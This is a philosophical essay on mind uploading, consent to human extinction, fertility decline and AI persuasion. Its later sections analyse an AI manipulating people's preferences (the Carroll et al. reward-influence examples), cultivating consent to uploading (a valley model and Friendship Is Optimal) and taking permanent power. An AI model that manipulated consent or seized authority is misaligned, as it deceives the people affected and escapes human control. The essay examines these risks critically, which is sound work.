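In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that doubt about survival makes uploading irrational even for someone who thinks it will probably work. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who argued that computers only manipulate symbols and can't think. Uploading is suicide if Searle is right, but if the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, the person survives and gains enormous powers. Someone who refuses to upload lives in either case, and can still have any improvements that leave the brain in place. Agar thinks even a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right is enough reason to refuse.

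Suppose a woman will live another 100 years if she stays in her body and another 1,000 if she uploads and survives. Multiplying the 1,000 years by her chance of survival gives the years she can expect from uploading:

| Chance of surviving | Expected years if she uploads | Years if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 100 |
| 30 per cent | 300 | 100 |
| 80 per cent | 800 | 100 |

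If every year counts equally, she should stay if her chance of surviving the upload is 5 per cent and upload if it is 30 per cent. At the 80 per cent chance Agar allows for argument's sake, uploading looks eight times better than staying.

To rescue the wager, Agar has to say that later years are worth less. He compares two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each is worth $100,000 on average, but most of us would keep the first, because $100 million wouldn't make us a hundred times better off. Likewise, 1,000 years of life might not be ten times as good as 100.

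Her chance of survival determines how much less they must be worth. At 30 per cent, staying is better only if 1,000 years are worth less than 3.3 times as much as 100. At 80 per cent, the limit is 1.25 times. Their value would fall below that limit if the value of a year halved every forty years, since the first 100 years would then contain about 82 per cent of the value of all 1,000. But a healthy year eighty years from now would then be worth only a quarter of one today. If value instead grew with the square root of the number of years, 1,000 years would be worth 3.16 times as much as 100. She should then upload at 80 per cent but, narrowly, stay at 30.

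Agar expects a steep decline because he thinks modest improvements would already satisfy most of our desires, such as to stay healthy, learn languages and play better bridge, leaving few that only a superintelligent machine could satisfy. He also worries that an upload might stop caring about its children, a prospect most parents would find chilling. Not everyone will share this view. In the PhilPapers survey, 45 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they wouldn't. The wager may be sound advice for people who would decline immortality, but it can't show that uploading is irrational for everyone.

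The wager also depends on how long a person could live without uploading. Agar expects medicine to extend ordinary lives enormously before uploading becomes possible. If people could live 1,000 years in their own bodies, they would have no reason to upload for the sake of a longer life. But for a woman with six months to live, even a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 years may be worth taking, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone like her.

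Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that we can't live by a rule against doing anything that might kill us, because too many actions might. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the slightest chance of death is reason enough not to upload, since driving to dinner also carries a slight chance. It is a weaker answer if the chance is 20 per cent, because nobody would drive to dinner at that risk.

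Agar may even have overestimated the chance of surviving uploading. He treats survival as certain if computers can be conscious, but a conscious upload could still be someone else, and the scan could be poor. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that uploads are conscious, a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be her, and a 75 per cent chance that the scan is accurate enough. Her chance of surviving is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30 per cent, even though she is fairly optimistic about each condition.

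A person can validly consent to a bad bet, as some mountaineers do, so the wager doesn't show that nobody can consent to uploading. But a person can't weigh the bet without some idea of her chances and of the life she would have without uploading.

### Choosing a life nobody can imagine

Even if the woman knew she would survive, she might not be able to judge whether the extra 1,000 years were worth having. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we normally make big personal choices by imagining what each outcome would be like for us. We can't do this with a radically new experience, because we learn what it is like only by having it. Some experiences also change what we care about. Paul imagines people who have the chance to become vampires. Their friends who have already done so all recommend it, but the change may have altered what those friends value.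 On her account, nobody could rationally choose to become a vampire, or a parent, by comparing what life would be like with and without the change.

Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat the value of such an experience as one more thing we are unsure about. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a year as an upload is worth 1.5 ordinary years, a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 0.8, and a 20 per cent chance that it is so bad that it counts as minus 0.5. On average it is worth 0.75 + 0.24 − 0.10, or 0.89 of an ordinary year. A 30 per cent chance of living a thousand such years would then be worth 267 ordinary years.

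The method is sound, but it needs figures, which the first person to upload can only guess. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask millions of parents. It is also unclear whether the figures should reflect the person's values before or after uploading. A mother's upload might rate its own life highly even though it no longer cared about her children, and she would have to decide how much that rating should count. Pettigrew's later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving some weight to the values a person has now and some to those she will have later. Paul objects that someone who relies on statistics about other people isn't really choosing from her own point of view. She suggests that we can instead choose a new life to discover what it is like.

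In medicine, people consent to things that nobody has experienced. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) begins its case for uploading with an imagined patient whose aneurysm is about to burst and whose doctor suggests an untested operation. In 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist with a failing heart, became the first person to receive a permanent artificial one. He signed an eleven-page consent form and lived for 112 days attached to an air compressor. He couldn't have known what that would be like, but he knew that he was dying and that the device might fail. His doctors also gave him a key to turn it off.

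Clark's case suggests that a person can consent to an experience without knowing what it will be like. The case gives less support to a company selling destructive uploading to healthy people. They aren't dying, they can't return to their bodies if they regret the decision, and no doctor can check afterwards whether they survived.

### What a clinic would have to tell her

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. By this standard, a clinic offering uploading could hardly fail to mention a serious chance that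 the procedure would kill the patient, even if the reasons for expecting death are philosophical.

Before a customer signed, the clinic would have to tell her:

- what will happen to her brain, and the last moment at which she can stop
- how closely the model copies a brain, and what it leaves out
- that she may die even if every machine works perfectly, with the best case for and against survival
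- what she can expect if she refuses, including other treatments and whether a safer method is likely soon
- who will control the computer, and whether they can pause, copy, alter or delete the upload
- whether the upload can end its own life if that life turns out to be unbearable
- who will keep her home, her money and custody of her children if her body survives
- who profits if she agrees

The clinic shouldn't give a patient a single figure for her chance of survival as if somebody had measured it. In 1967, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard told Louis Washkansky and his wife that a heart transplant had an 80 per cent chance of success. Nobody had transplanted a human heart before, so he had little basis for the number, and Washkansky died eighteen days after the operation. An honest clinic would tell the patient which parts of its estimate engineers can test and which depend on an unsettled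 argument. It should also ask her to explain in her own words how she might die, then give her some months to think it over.

### Why happy uploads don't settle it

Once a few thousand people had uploaded, a customer would want to ask them how it went. Chalmers expects them to say that everything seems the same and that they are still here. He thinks this would convince most people, and that doubts about gradual uploading would come to seem "faintly ridiculous".

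But a good copy would say these things whether or not the original person had survived, and if she had died, she couldn't contradict it. The copy would remember her childhood and the morning of the scan, and it would feel, or at least report, that it had simply woken up, without lying. Agar points out that a machine without consciousness could do the equivalent of looking inward and then insist that it was conscious, unaware that it was deceiving anyone.

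Gradual uploading doesn't avoid the problem. Agar compares it to Alzheimer's disease in someone with a hidden electronic assistant that supplies every name she forgets. She would still do everything she used to do, so she would never notice her mind shrinking. A monthly chance to stop uploading is of little use if nothing would ever prompt the person to take it.

The uploads' reports are still useful evidence about the scan. If uploads correctly answer their sisters' questions about childhood holidays, that suggests a good scan, while complaints of confusion or missing memories would suggest a bad one. Suppose thousands of good reports raise the woman's confidence in the scan from 75 to 99 per cent. Her chance of surviving rises from 30 per cent to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 40 per cent. If uploads would give the same reports whether or not they were conscious, and whether or not they were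 the people who had signed the forms, a million more good reports would leave her chance at about 40 per cent.

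## Whose agreement is needed, and how many refusals keep humanity going

Suppose 9,999 of a town's 10,000 residents have consented to destructive uploading. They understand the risk, nobody has pressured them, and they want the whole town to be uploaded together. The last resident refuses. Technicians who scanned him anyway would violate his right not to be killed, and his neighbours' consent would not change that.

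### What a majority can decide

A waiver releases someone only from duties to the person who gives it. Each of the 9,999 neighbours can release the technicians from their duty to that neighbour, but only the postman can release them from their duty to him. Neither his wife nor a referendum can do it for him.

Majorities can bind people who disagree when everyone has to live with the same decision. A country must drive on one side of the road, so people who prefer the other side must go along. Having children and keeping one's body are different, because a woman can do either even if her neighbours don't. If a country voted for universal childlessness, those who voted against it would still be free to have children.

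Authority is more like the rule of the road, which has to be the same for everyone. An army can't obey an AI on behalf of the majority and a human general on behalf of everyone else. If any change of government needed everyone's agreement, one citizen could preserve a constitution that all the others hated. People who lose an ordinary vote have a reason to accept the result, though, because they may win the next one. A permanent transfer of authority removes that reason. Sixty per cent of voters can fairly choose an AI government for ten years, but not one that the other 40 per cent would never have a chance to vote out.

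Rousseau thought that majority rule itself depends on an earlier, unanimous agreement to use it, and that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should be to unanimous. Requiring nine votes in ten would make a hasty transfer of power to AI less likely, but the remaining tenth would still permanently lose a power they had not agreed to give up. Leaving them a territory with its own government would be fairer, provided the neighboring AI did not interfere.

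### People who cannot agree

Small children can't waive their rights, and whoever acts for them has to protect their interests. Parents can therefore approve an operation on their son's appendix but can't sell his kidney.

An English court applied this limit to sterilisation in *Re D* (1976). A mother and a doctor had agreed to sterilise an eleven-year-old girl with a condition that affected her development. The judge stopped the operation because it would have deprived the girl of a basic right to have children, and because she would probably be able to decide for herself when she was older.

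Courts disagree about when someone who will never be able to consent may be sterilised. In *Re Eve* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let a mother have her adult daughter sterilised, and held that courts should never authorise sterilisation without consent unless there was a medical reason. A year later, the House of Lords allowed doctors to sterilise a seventeen-year-old with a severe intellectual disability because it judged this was best for her. Under either approach, relatives could not consent to a sterilisation for the purpose of ending humanity.

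Uploading a child is harder to judge if she is dying, since parents can already consent to a risky operation when it is a child's only hope. The parents of a healthy child have no such reason and should let her decide as an adult. Rousseau's remark about children implies that they also can't give up her future say in how she is governed.

Children therefore delay any consensual end to humanity. About 2.6 billion people, or 32 per cent of the world, are under 20, according to the population figures used in *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman 2025). Even if every adult agreed today to have no children, most of them would still have to decide for themselves. A girl born this year won't be an adult until 2044, and she could still change her mind and have a child until about 2075. Until then, adults would have to keep maternity wards and schools open in case her generation wanted them.

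### What dissenters lose when others leave

A man who wants children may find that every woman he meets has decided against having them. This may be the greatest loss of his life, but nobody has violated his rights, because no woman owed him a family. The same is true if his friends upload their minds or his chapel choir has no singers left. People also lose friends and choir members when others emigrate, and the emigrants don't wrong them by leaving.

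Some losses are different because someone had a duty to prevent them. A child has a claim to an education, so a government can't refuse to teach her because only three other pupils remain in the district. It might send a teacher twice a week or pay for her to board elsewhere. A pregnant woman has a claim to medical care, even if she is the only pregnant woman in the county. An old man who paid into a pension for forty years has a claim to be paid, but he can't complain that his neighbours had too few children to fund it.

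In these cases, we can ask whether someone could give the dissenter what he needs without giving up control of her own body or family. A government can hire a midwife, but a stranger can't become a man's wife, or have the children who would grow up to be the nurses he needs at eighty, without giving up that control.

Duties can also limit how people leave. The only doctor in a village may retire, but she may not walk out halfway through an operation. If most people uploaded, they might still own the farms and power stations that people with bodies need. Locke thought that someone in extreme want had a right to a share of another person's surplus. On that view, uploads would violate their former neighbours' rights if they left their farmland idle while those neighbours went hungry, even though each upload had been free to leave.

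Departures also make it hard to know what the last people to leave really want. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd can riot although hardly anyone in it set out to. His model also applies to uploading. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, one will upload whatever the others do, another will upload once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. Everyone ends up uploading, although 99 of them would have stayed if nobody had gone before them. If the second person had waited for two others instead of one, only the first would have left.

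The hundredth villager may have signed because the shop had shut and he was lonely. No neighbour wronged him by leaving, but his signature is poor evidence that he wanted the village to end. If he signed because nobody would sell him food, the sellers may also have exploited his need.

### How few refusals it takes

If 99.99 per cent of 8.2 billion people agreed to have no children, 820,000 would refuse. The population is now nearer 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, which adds about 10,000 refusers. Torres cites estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity for our species to persist. Humanity could therefore survive if one person in every 205,000 refused, on the upper estimate, or one in about 55 million, on the lower.

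These refusers would have to be able to have children. About 22 per cent of the world's people are women aged 15 to 44, so a random 820,000 refusers would include about 180,000 such women. The refusers would also have to find one another. If one person in 10,000 refused, a city of a million people would have about 100 refusers. If one in 205,000 refused, it would have only about five, and perhaps one of them would be a woman young enough to have a baby. An AI that ran everyone's messages and maps could keep refusers apart without physical force.

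Genetic diversity isn't enough to keep a small population safe, either. Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that a small population is vulnerable to threats that a larger one could survive. A single epidemic or failed harvest might wipe out a population of 40,000 living in one valley. But if the 820,000 had an ordinary mix of ages and averaged three children per woman, their descendants would number 8.2 billion again in about 26 generations, or less than 800 years.

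Humanity can end through people choosing not to have children only if almost nobody refuses. If each person had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, about 82 million people would refuse. For fewer than 40,000 to refuse, about 99.9995 per cent of people would have to agree.

A free vote can come close to unanimity. In 2013, only three of the 1,517 Falkland Islanders who voted opposed remaining a British territory. But they were a small community with a shared history, and most had long since decided. In 2002, Iraqi officials announced that all 11,445,638 eligible voters had backed Saddam Hussein, and few people outside Iraq believed the voters wanted this. Rousseau, who wanted near-unanimity on serious questions, also warned that fear and flattery can produce it.

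Worldwide agreement would be more surprising than either result. The Amish alone number about 400,000, ten times the upper estimate for a viable population, and most regard large families as a blessing from God. Anyone claiming that humanity had freely chosen to end would have to explain how the Amish and every community like them came to agree.

Near-unanimity should make us much more suspicious of manipulation, though it doesn't prove it. If honest argument had a one in 10,000 chance of producing near-unanimity and manipulation had a one in 100 chance, seeing it would multiply the odds of manipulation by 100.

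A few thousand people can keep the species going by having children, but they can't preserve human authority by voting against an AI government, because they still have to live under it if they are outvoted.

### Ending without a decision

Humanity could also die out slowly, without any agreement, if people kept having too few children to replace themselves. Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries, because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. If women averaged 1.05, each generation would have half as many births as the one before. There are roughly 132 million births a year now, according to the UN projections in The Rio Times' *Latin America’s Baby Bust*. Halving that 27 times leaves about one birth a year, which would take around 800 years if a generation is 30 years.

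Small differences in fertility change the result a great deal:

| Children per woman | Births compared with the previous generation | Generations until about one birth a year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29 per cent | 15 | 450 |
| 1.05 | 50 per cent | 27 | 810 |
| 1.35 | 64 per cent | 42 | 1,270 |
| 1.84 | 88 per cent | 141 | 4,200 |

The end might come sooner, because at 1.05 children per woman the population would drop below 40,000 after about 18 generations. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports similar results from a fuller model. In that model, a rate of 1.35 leaves 10,000 people shortly after the year 3000, and a rate of 0.6 leads to extinction within 500 years.

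World fertility is still well above all of these rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put it at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In its central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fertility falls to 1.84 by 2100.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to shrink much earlier. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they estimate that global fertility is probably already below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they put global replacement nearer 2.2 children per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The exact year in which fertility falls below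 replacement is uncertain. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* notes that the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child, which may be less than the error in the data.

Swanson and Tayman give a much earlier date for extinction, 2394. The number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they assume it will keep falling at that rate. By 2109, the world's fertility rate would be roughly 0.6, lower than South Korea's today. Five years of data can't support such a forecast, but the calculation does show what would happen if the decline never stopped.

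### Would high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

Past recoveries from low fertility have been weak. According to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories by 2006. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from women having children they had postponed. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore look at how many children women have over their lifetimes, and find that where this number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They add that government incentives can change the yearly figures a lot without changing family size much.

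A more serious argument that the decline will reverse is that if some groups have many children and most of those children stay in them, these groups will make up a growing share of the population until the whole population grows again. *Composition Beats Collapse* models this and concludes that extinction is unlikely even if every country stays below replacement, because religious communities within those countries would keep growing. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* describes another model, in which children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In that model, world fertility starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 by 2100, instead of 1.82.

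Whether this works depends on how many children leave. Suppose women in a religious community have four children each and 60 per cent of the children stay. The community then keeps 2.4 children per woman, so it grows. If only half stay, the figure is 2.0 and the community slowly shrinks, unless it attracts converts. *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* makes this objection and adds that fertility is now falling in high-fertility groups too. If the women in this community had three children each and 60 per cent stayed, the figure would fall to 1.8.

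Nobody knows which side is right about the size of the future population, but for low birth rates to cause extinction, every community, however small or isolated, would have to fall below replacement and stay there. A single community that kept its numbers steady would keep humanity going, if no disaster struck it. Extinction through low birth rates is therefore much less likely than a world with far fewer people.

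### Who would have agreed to the slow ending?

At 1.05 children per woman, between about 4 and 8 billion more people would be born before the end, depending on how soon the halving began. Almost all of the 27 generations whose choices would end humanity are still unborn. A woman in 2300 might be thinking of her small flat and demanding job when she chooses between having one child and two. She might want humanity to continue, and even vote for that, while hoping that other people would have the children. No one would have to decide whether the species should go on until near the end, when the last few thousand people could count one another.

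Humanity would not have consented to this ending, because nobody would have asked it to. But its consent would not be needed if people made their own choices freely. A couple who stop at one child do not owe it to their neighbours to have another, even if every couple does the same for 800 years. If AI systems discouraged people from having children, we would have to judge their influence on each person separately, since there would be no global agreement to examine.

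### The burden on the last generation

However humanity ends, some people will be the last. Handfield thinks that most of the harm falls on them. In Handfield's *A good exit*, a generation's wellbeing has two parts:

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

Here p_i stands for the private goods that generation i produces and enjoys itself, such as health and friendship. The shared goods, s_i(n), come from later generations carrying on generation i's projects, so they depend on n, the total number of generations. For example, a woman who spends forty years breeding disease-resistant chestnut trees gains something if people plant them after her death, and she loses that if nobody comes after her.

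Suppose each generation has private goods worth 10, plus shared goods worth 3 if another generation follows. The last generation then has 10 instead of 13. If its members had children, they would have 13, and their children would become the last generation, with 10. Having children would pass the loss to people who would otherwise never have existed. Each generation therefore has a reason to postpone the end, even though some generation must eventually bear the loss.

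Handfield argues that this will one day produce a tragic conflict. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and later the universe will run short of usable energy. If the next generation's private goods would be worth minus 8, parents could still gain 3 by having children to carry on their projects, but the children's lives would be wretched. He concludes that it might then be better for humanity to end, although its last members would have strong reasons to want it to continue.

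The loss of shared goods is a real harm, but it doesn't violate anyone's rights. The chestnut breeder has a reason to hope that other people will have children, and perhaps to have some herself, but nobody owes it to her to have them. If she chose childlessness knowing what it would mean for her work, she accepted the loss. People born just before births stop have the strongest complaint, because they will live longest in the emptying world and had no part in their elders' choices. The adults who brought them into it owe them a plan for their old age.

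### Phasing humanity out

Benatar recognises that the last people's lives might be miserable. According to Torres, Benatar therefore accepts that creating some new people might be justified to make the end less harsh, an idea he calls "phased extinction".

Swanson and Tayman project that if all births had stopped in 2024, nobody would be under 20 by 2044 or under 65 by 2089, and the last people would die by 2134. In a similar calculation with United Nations data, about 2.4 billion people would still be alive in 2085, all over 60. Swanson and Tayman think humanity would effectively end around then, because almost nobody would be fit enough to look after the rest.

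In their projection of a gradual decline, only 1,694 people are left in 2324, and the last person under 65 reaches that age around 2359. Fewer than 1,700 people would then grow old with nobody younger to help, instead of roughly 2 billion. The exact figures for such a tiny population are unreliable, but a gradual decline would clearly leave far fewer people without younger help.

The gradual ending also has a drawback, especially for Benatar, because it involves billions more births and he thinks each one harms the child. The old would also be a heavy burden for centuries, since 43 per cent of people would be 65 or over by 2124. If parents had children partly so that someone could nurse the old, those children could complain about being forced into the job by society, but they would have much less to complain about if they had good lives and could choose other work.

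### Would care by machines be enough?

Machines that could cook, lift patients and treat illness would remove most of the case for phasing humanity out gradually, because billions of old people could manage without anyone younger. Care robots have a mixed record so far. *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by the anthropologist James Wright, reports that several robots tried in a Japanese nursing home made more work for the staff. Later machines may do much better, but a last generation would need them to work for decades with no younger people to repair them.

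Good physical care also wouldn't relieve all of the loss. A man may be clean, well fed and free of pain, and still miss the grandchildren he hoped for. Torres describes a further kind of suffering that ordinary disasters don't cause, because people in them can at least tell one another that the world isn't ending.

Machines might make up for the loss of some shared goods. Handfield says in a footnote that cultural continuity matters here, and that those who continue our projects need not be human. If unrelated aliens happened to breed the same chestnut trees, that would add nothing to the breeder's life. A machine that had learned from her notebooks and carried on her trials might give her much of what she wanted, at least if it could value the work as she did. Machines would be less help to members of a chapel who had hoped that people would go on singing there.

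A claim to care is also a claim against someone, and eventually no human engineer or nurse would be left to meet it. People planning to be the last generation would therefore have to find out in advance whether machines could be trusted to provide that care. They could let machines run a few nursing homes for twenty years, while some nurses were still young enough to take over if the machines failed.

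## How far consent counts when the AI set out to obtain it

A last generation might choose not to have children because the AI that will care for them recommended it. We can then ask whether these people wrong anyone by ending humanity, and also whether the AI wronged them by leading them to that choice.

Whether an AI wrongs anyone by persuading people is a separate question from whether those people wrong anyone by agreeing. Suppose an AI falsely tells a couple that their children would probably inherit a painful disease, and they decide not to have any. The couple have wronged nobody, because the children never exist, but the AI has wronged the couple. Now suppose an AI honestly makes the case for permanent rule by machines, and a parliament accepts it although 40 per cent of voters object. The parliament wrongs those voters. The AI doesn't wrong them by making the argument, but it would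 if it then took power.

### What a human advocate may do

In an unfinished paper, Knutsson (2022) asks what someone may do if they think that human extinction would be less bad than our continued existence. He focuses on ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence, or advising on a biotechnology that might cure diseases but carries some risk of ending humanity. He sets aside killing, forced sterilisation and sabotage.

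He argues that publishing, advising and holding office are generally permissible. He doesn't claim the same about lobbying, manipulating people or leaving out inconvenient facts, though people do these things too. He claims only that if others may do them, so may someone with this view of extinction, unless there is a special reason against it, and he finds none. Such a person may simply care about those who suffer most, and needn't be acting from hatred. The view may be dangerous, but so are many others, including the view that almost anything is justified to keep humanity alive, which could be used to defend attacking another country first.

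Knutsson's argument is convincing when the persuader is human. Someone who writes a book urging people not to have children wrongs none of her readers. But he assumes an open society where people advocate for different sides, and he accepts that the argument may not hold in a dictatorship. An AI could make a society less open even if nobody changed the law.

The AI could be far more persuasive than its opponents, as AI already was against debate champions in the experiments described earlier. It could also advise everyone at once. A patient who doubts her doctor can normally ask another, but if both doctors consult the same AI, the second opinion isn't independent of the first. And the AI might control people's alternatives. If it set the childcare budget, it could argue that parenthood is exhausting and then make that true by closing nurseries, which an author making the same argument couldn't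 do.

Knutsson's discussion of professional duties suggests a further difference. He imagines someone who shares his view of extinction and is employed to watch for asteroids. Knutsson thinks this person may take the job, but he grants that the role might not allow them to let an asteroid through. An AI assistant is in a similar position because people consult it for their own purposes. A family doctor may publish a book against having children, but she shouldn't promote its message during an appointment about a sore knee.

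### Why a rule requiring consent gives an AI reason to seek it

Suppose engineers build an AI to produce as much of some value as it can without violating any claim that its holder has not waived. In symbols, the AI chooses the plan *a* with the highest value V(a), provided that

K(a) ⊆ W

K(a) is the set of claims that the plan would infringe without a waiver, and W is the set of claims that people have waived. If W were fixed, the rule would forbid some plans whatever the AI did. But people decide what to waive after hearing from the AI, so it can make a forbidden plan permissible by getting them to waive more claims.

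Suppose a valley has 1,000 residents. The AI values leaving them alone at 10, and it values uploading them all and filling the valley with computers that run happy minds at 100. Uploading destroys their brains. A twenty-year campaign to win their consent would subtract 10 units of value.

| Plan | Value to the AI | Claims infringed without a waiver | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload everyone by force | 100 | 1,000 people's claims not to be killed | No |
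| Leave people alone | 10 | None | Yes |
| Cultivate consent, then upload everyone | 90 | None, if all the waivers are valid | Yes |

The AI therefore cultivates consent, and would do so even if it expected to fail. A failed campaign is worth 0, the value of the unchanged valley minus the cost of the campaign. If the chance of success is *p*, the campaign is worth 90*p* on average, so it beats leaving people alone whenever *p* is above one in nine. If the AI valued the computers at a million instead of 100, a chance of about one in 100,000 would be enough.

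Everyone has to agree before the AI can use the whole valley. Once 999 people have signed, the last signature is worth 90 to the AI, because it raises the valley's value from 10 to 100. The AI then has the most reason to try to influence the person who has held out longest.

Designers could add rules against threats and lies. Suppose these rules cut the campaign's value to the AI from 90 to 60. The AI would still prefer the campaign to leaving people alone, and it would look for methods the rules didn't forbid, such as choosing which truths to mention.

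An AI can have a reason to seek consent without being sinister, just as surgeons and property developers can. Consent protects a patient because she can refuse for her own reasons and the surgeon can do little about it. If he could get her to agree whenever he needed her to, her agreement would no longer be evidence that the operation suited her.

The rule restrains an AI even less when the AI promotes childlessness. A couple can decide not to have children without releasing anyone from a duty, so the AI doesn't need a waiver from them. It only has to persuade them, which the rule allows unless the AI lies to them, threatens them or infringes some other claim in the process.

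### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Building an AI that gives people what they want, or what they would want on reflection, as under Bostrom's moral permissibility target, may not avoid this problem, because an AI can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of this influence.

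They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts step by step. At each step the AI is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. One fixed reward function sets all the rewards, and the AI tries to make their expected total as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects her judgements, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The AI's actions can now change θ as well as the world:

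T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching the new state s′ and new frame of mind θ′ after action *a*. The reward also depends on θ, so the same event can score well by a person's later judgement and badly by her earlier one.

In the paper's simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would now rate seeing them at −100, but once he believed them, he would rate seeing more at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, three rounds of conspiracy theories score 100 in total (−100 + 100 + 100). An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, even though the idea would appall him now.

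Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a person could have either of two sets of values, and the AI can move her from the first to the second but nothing can move her back. If the change would raise her long-run average satisfaction above the best she could reach without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. For example, a woman who longs for a child and can't find a partner may face years of frustration. An AI designed to maximize her satisfaction would have a reason to remove the longing, whether or not she wants to lose it today.

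One paper judges whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing how her values develop with how they would have developed had the AI done nothing. It then examines eight goals that designers might give an AI.

| Judgements the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It changes her early so that she is easier to satisfy later |
| Her final ones | It may do anything that she ends up approving of |
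| Her initial ones | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the AI | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, but without altering how her values develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers about the next step only | It ignores slow harms, and may still influence her now |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
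| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's plan at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

An AI that serves someone's initial wishes can still have a reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. An AI serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he wanted to stop.

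The goal in the last row of the table is the most cautious. It would usually forbid uploading, because the woman would have to favour it both now, when she fears that the scan will kill her, and later, when she might be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues count this caution as a drawback, which it would be in a maths tutor. It looks more like a merit when the change is permanent and affects the whole species, though someone who is dying would lose a great deal by it.

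They also point out that the same numbers can describe very different kinds of influence. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with reading lessons, which a child hates at first and is later glad of, the sums could stay the same. Calculations of satisfaction therefore can't show whether the influence was legitimate, because that depends on how it worked.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgements shift over time. If someone's later answers reflect a better-formed view, an AI should follow them, but if the answers only fluctuate, it should use methods that tolerate noise. Designers therefore need to know why the answers changed. That is awkward if the AI caused the change, because it would then have a stake in how the change is explained.

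In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers govern how people's preferences develop instead of treating those preferences as fixed targets. They want changes to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Endorsement is the weakest of these safeguards, since people may come to endorse whatever was done to them. Signing an agreement can itself lead people to endorse it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure. A woman who pledges at 25 to remain childless may be more certain at 26 partly because she made the pledge, so any waiting period should come before she signs.

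### An AI that only needs a yes

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a fan fiction story by Iceman, shows how an AI might treat consent as an obstacle. A games company builds an AI modeled on Princess Celestia, a character from *My Little Pony*. The AI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", according to the summary on TV Tropes, a website where fans discuss stories. It is allowed to upload people into its virtual world only if they consent.

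The AI follows this rule, but the rule gives it no reason to prefer a considered yes to one given out of exhaustion. As a reader complains on TV Tropes, the AI will keep asking however often someone refuses, and it counts a yes blurted out in anger. Another comment there says that it understands people so well, and has so much influence over events, that it could arrange for almost anyone to agree.

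Fans also disagree about what sort of story it is. The site describes it as cosmic horror that some people mistook for wish-fulfilment. Both responses are understandable, because the uploaded characters may enjoy their new lives and the AI may still have wronged them in how it obtained their agreement.

The blog post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) objects that no AI built by then resembled this one, which treats everything else as a means to a single goal. But the problem doesn't require such an AI. If a company rewarded a chatbot for each completed uploading form, the chatbot could learn to ask again after a refusal without having any plan for humanity.

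### What the law asks of a trusted adviser

English courts have long dealt with people who willingly gave property to someone they trusted. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its head, Miss Skinner, most of what she owned. After leaving, she asked for some of it back. Lord Justice Lindley found no pressure beyond what came with life in the sisterhood, and thought she had acted from her own enthusiasm. Even so, he held that she could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she hadn't waited too long to ask. No independent person had told her that her vows had no legal force, so nobody could know what she would have done with that advice.

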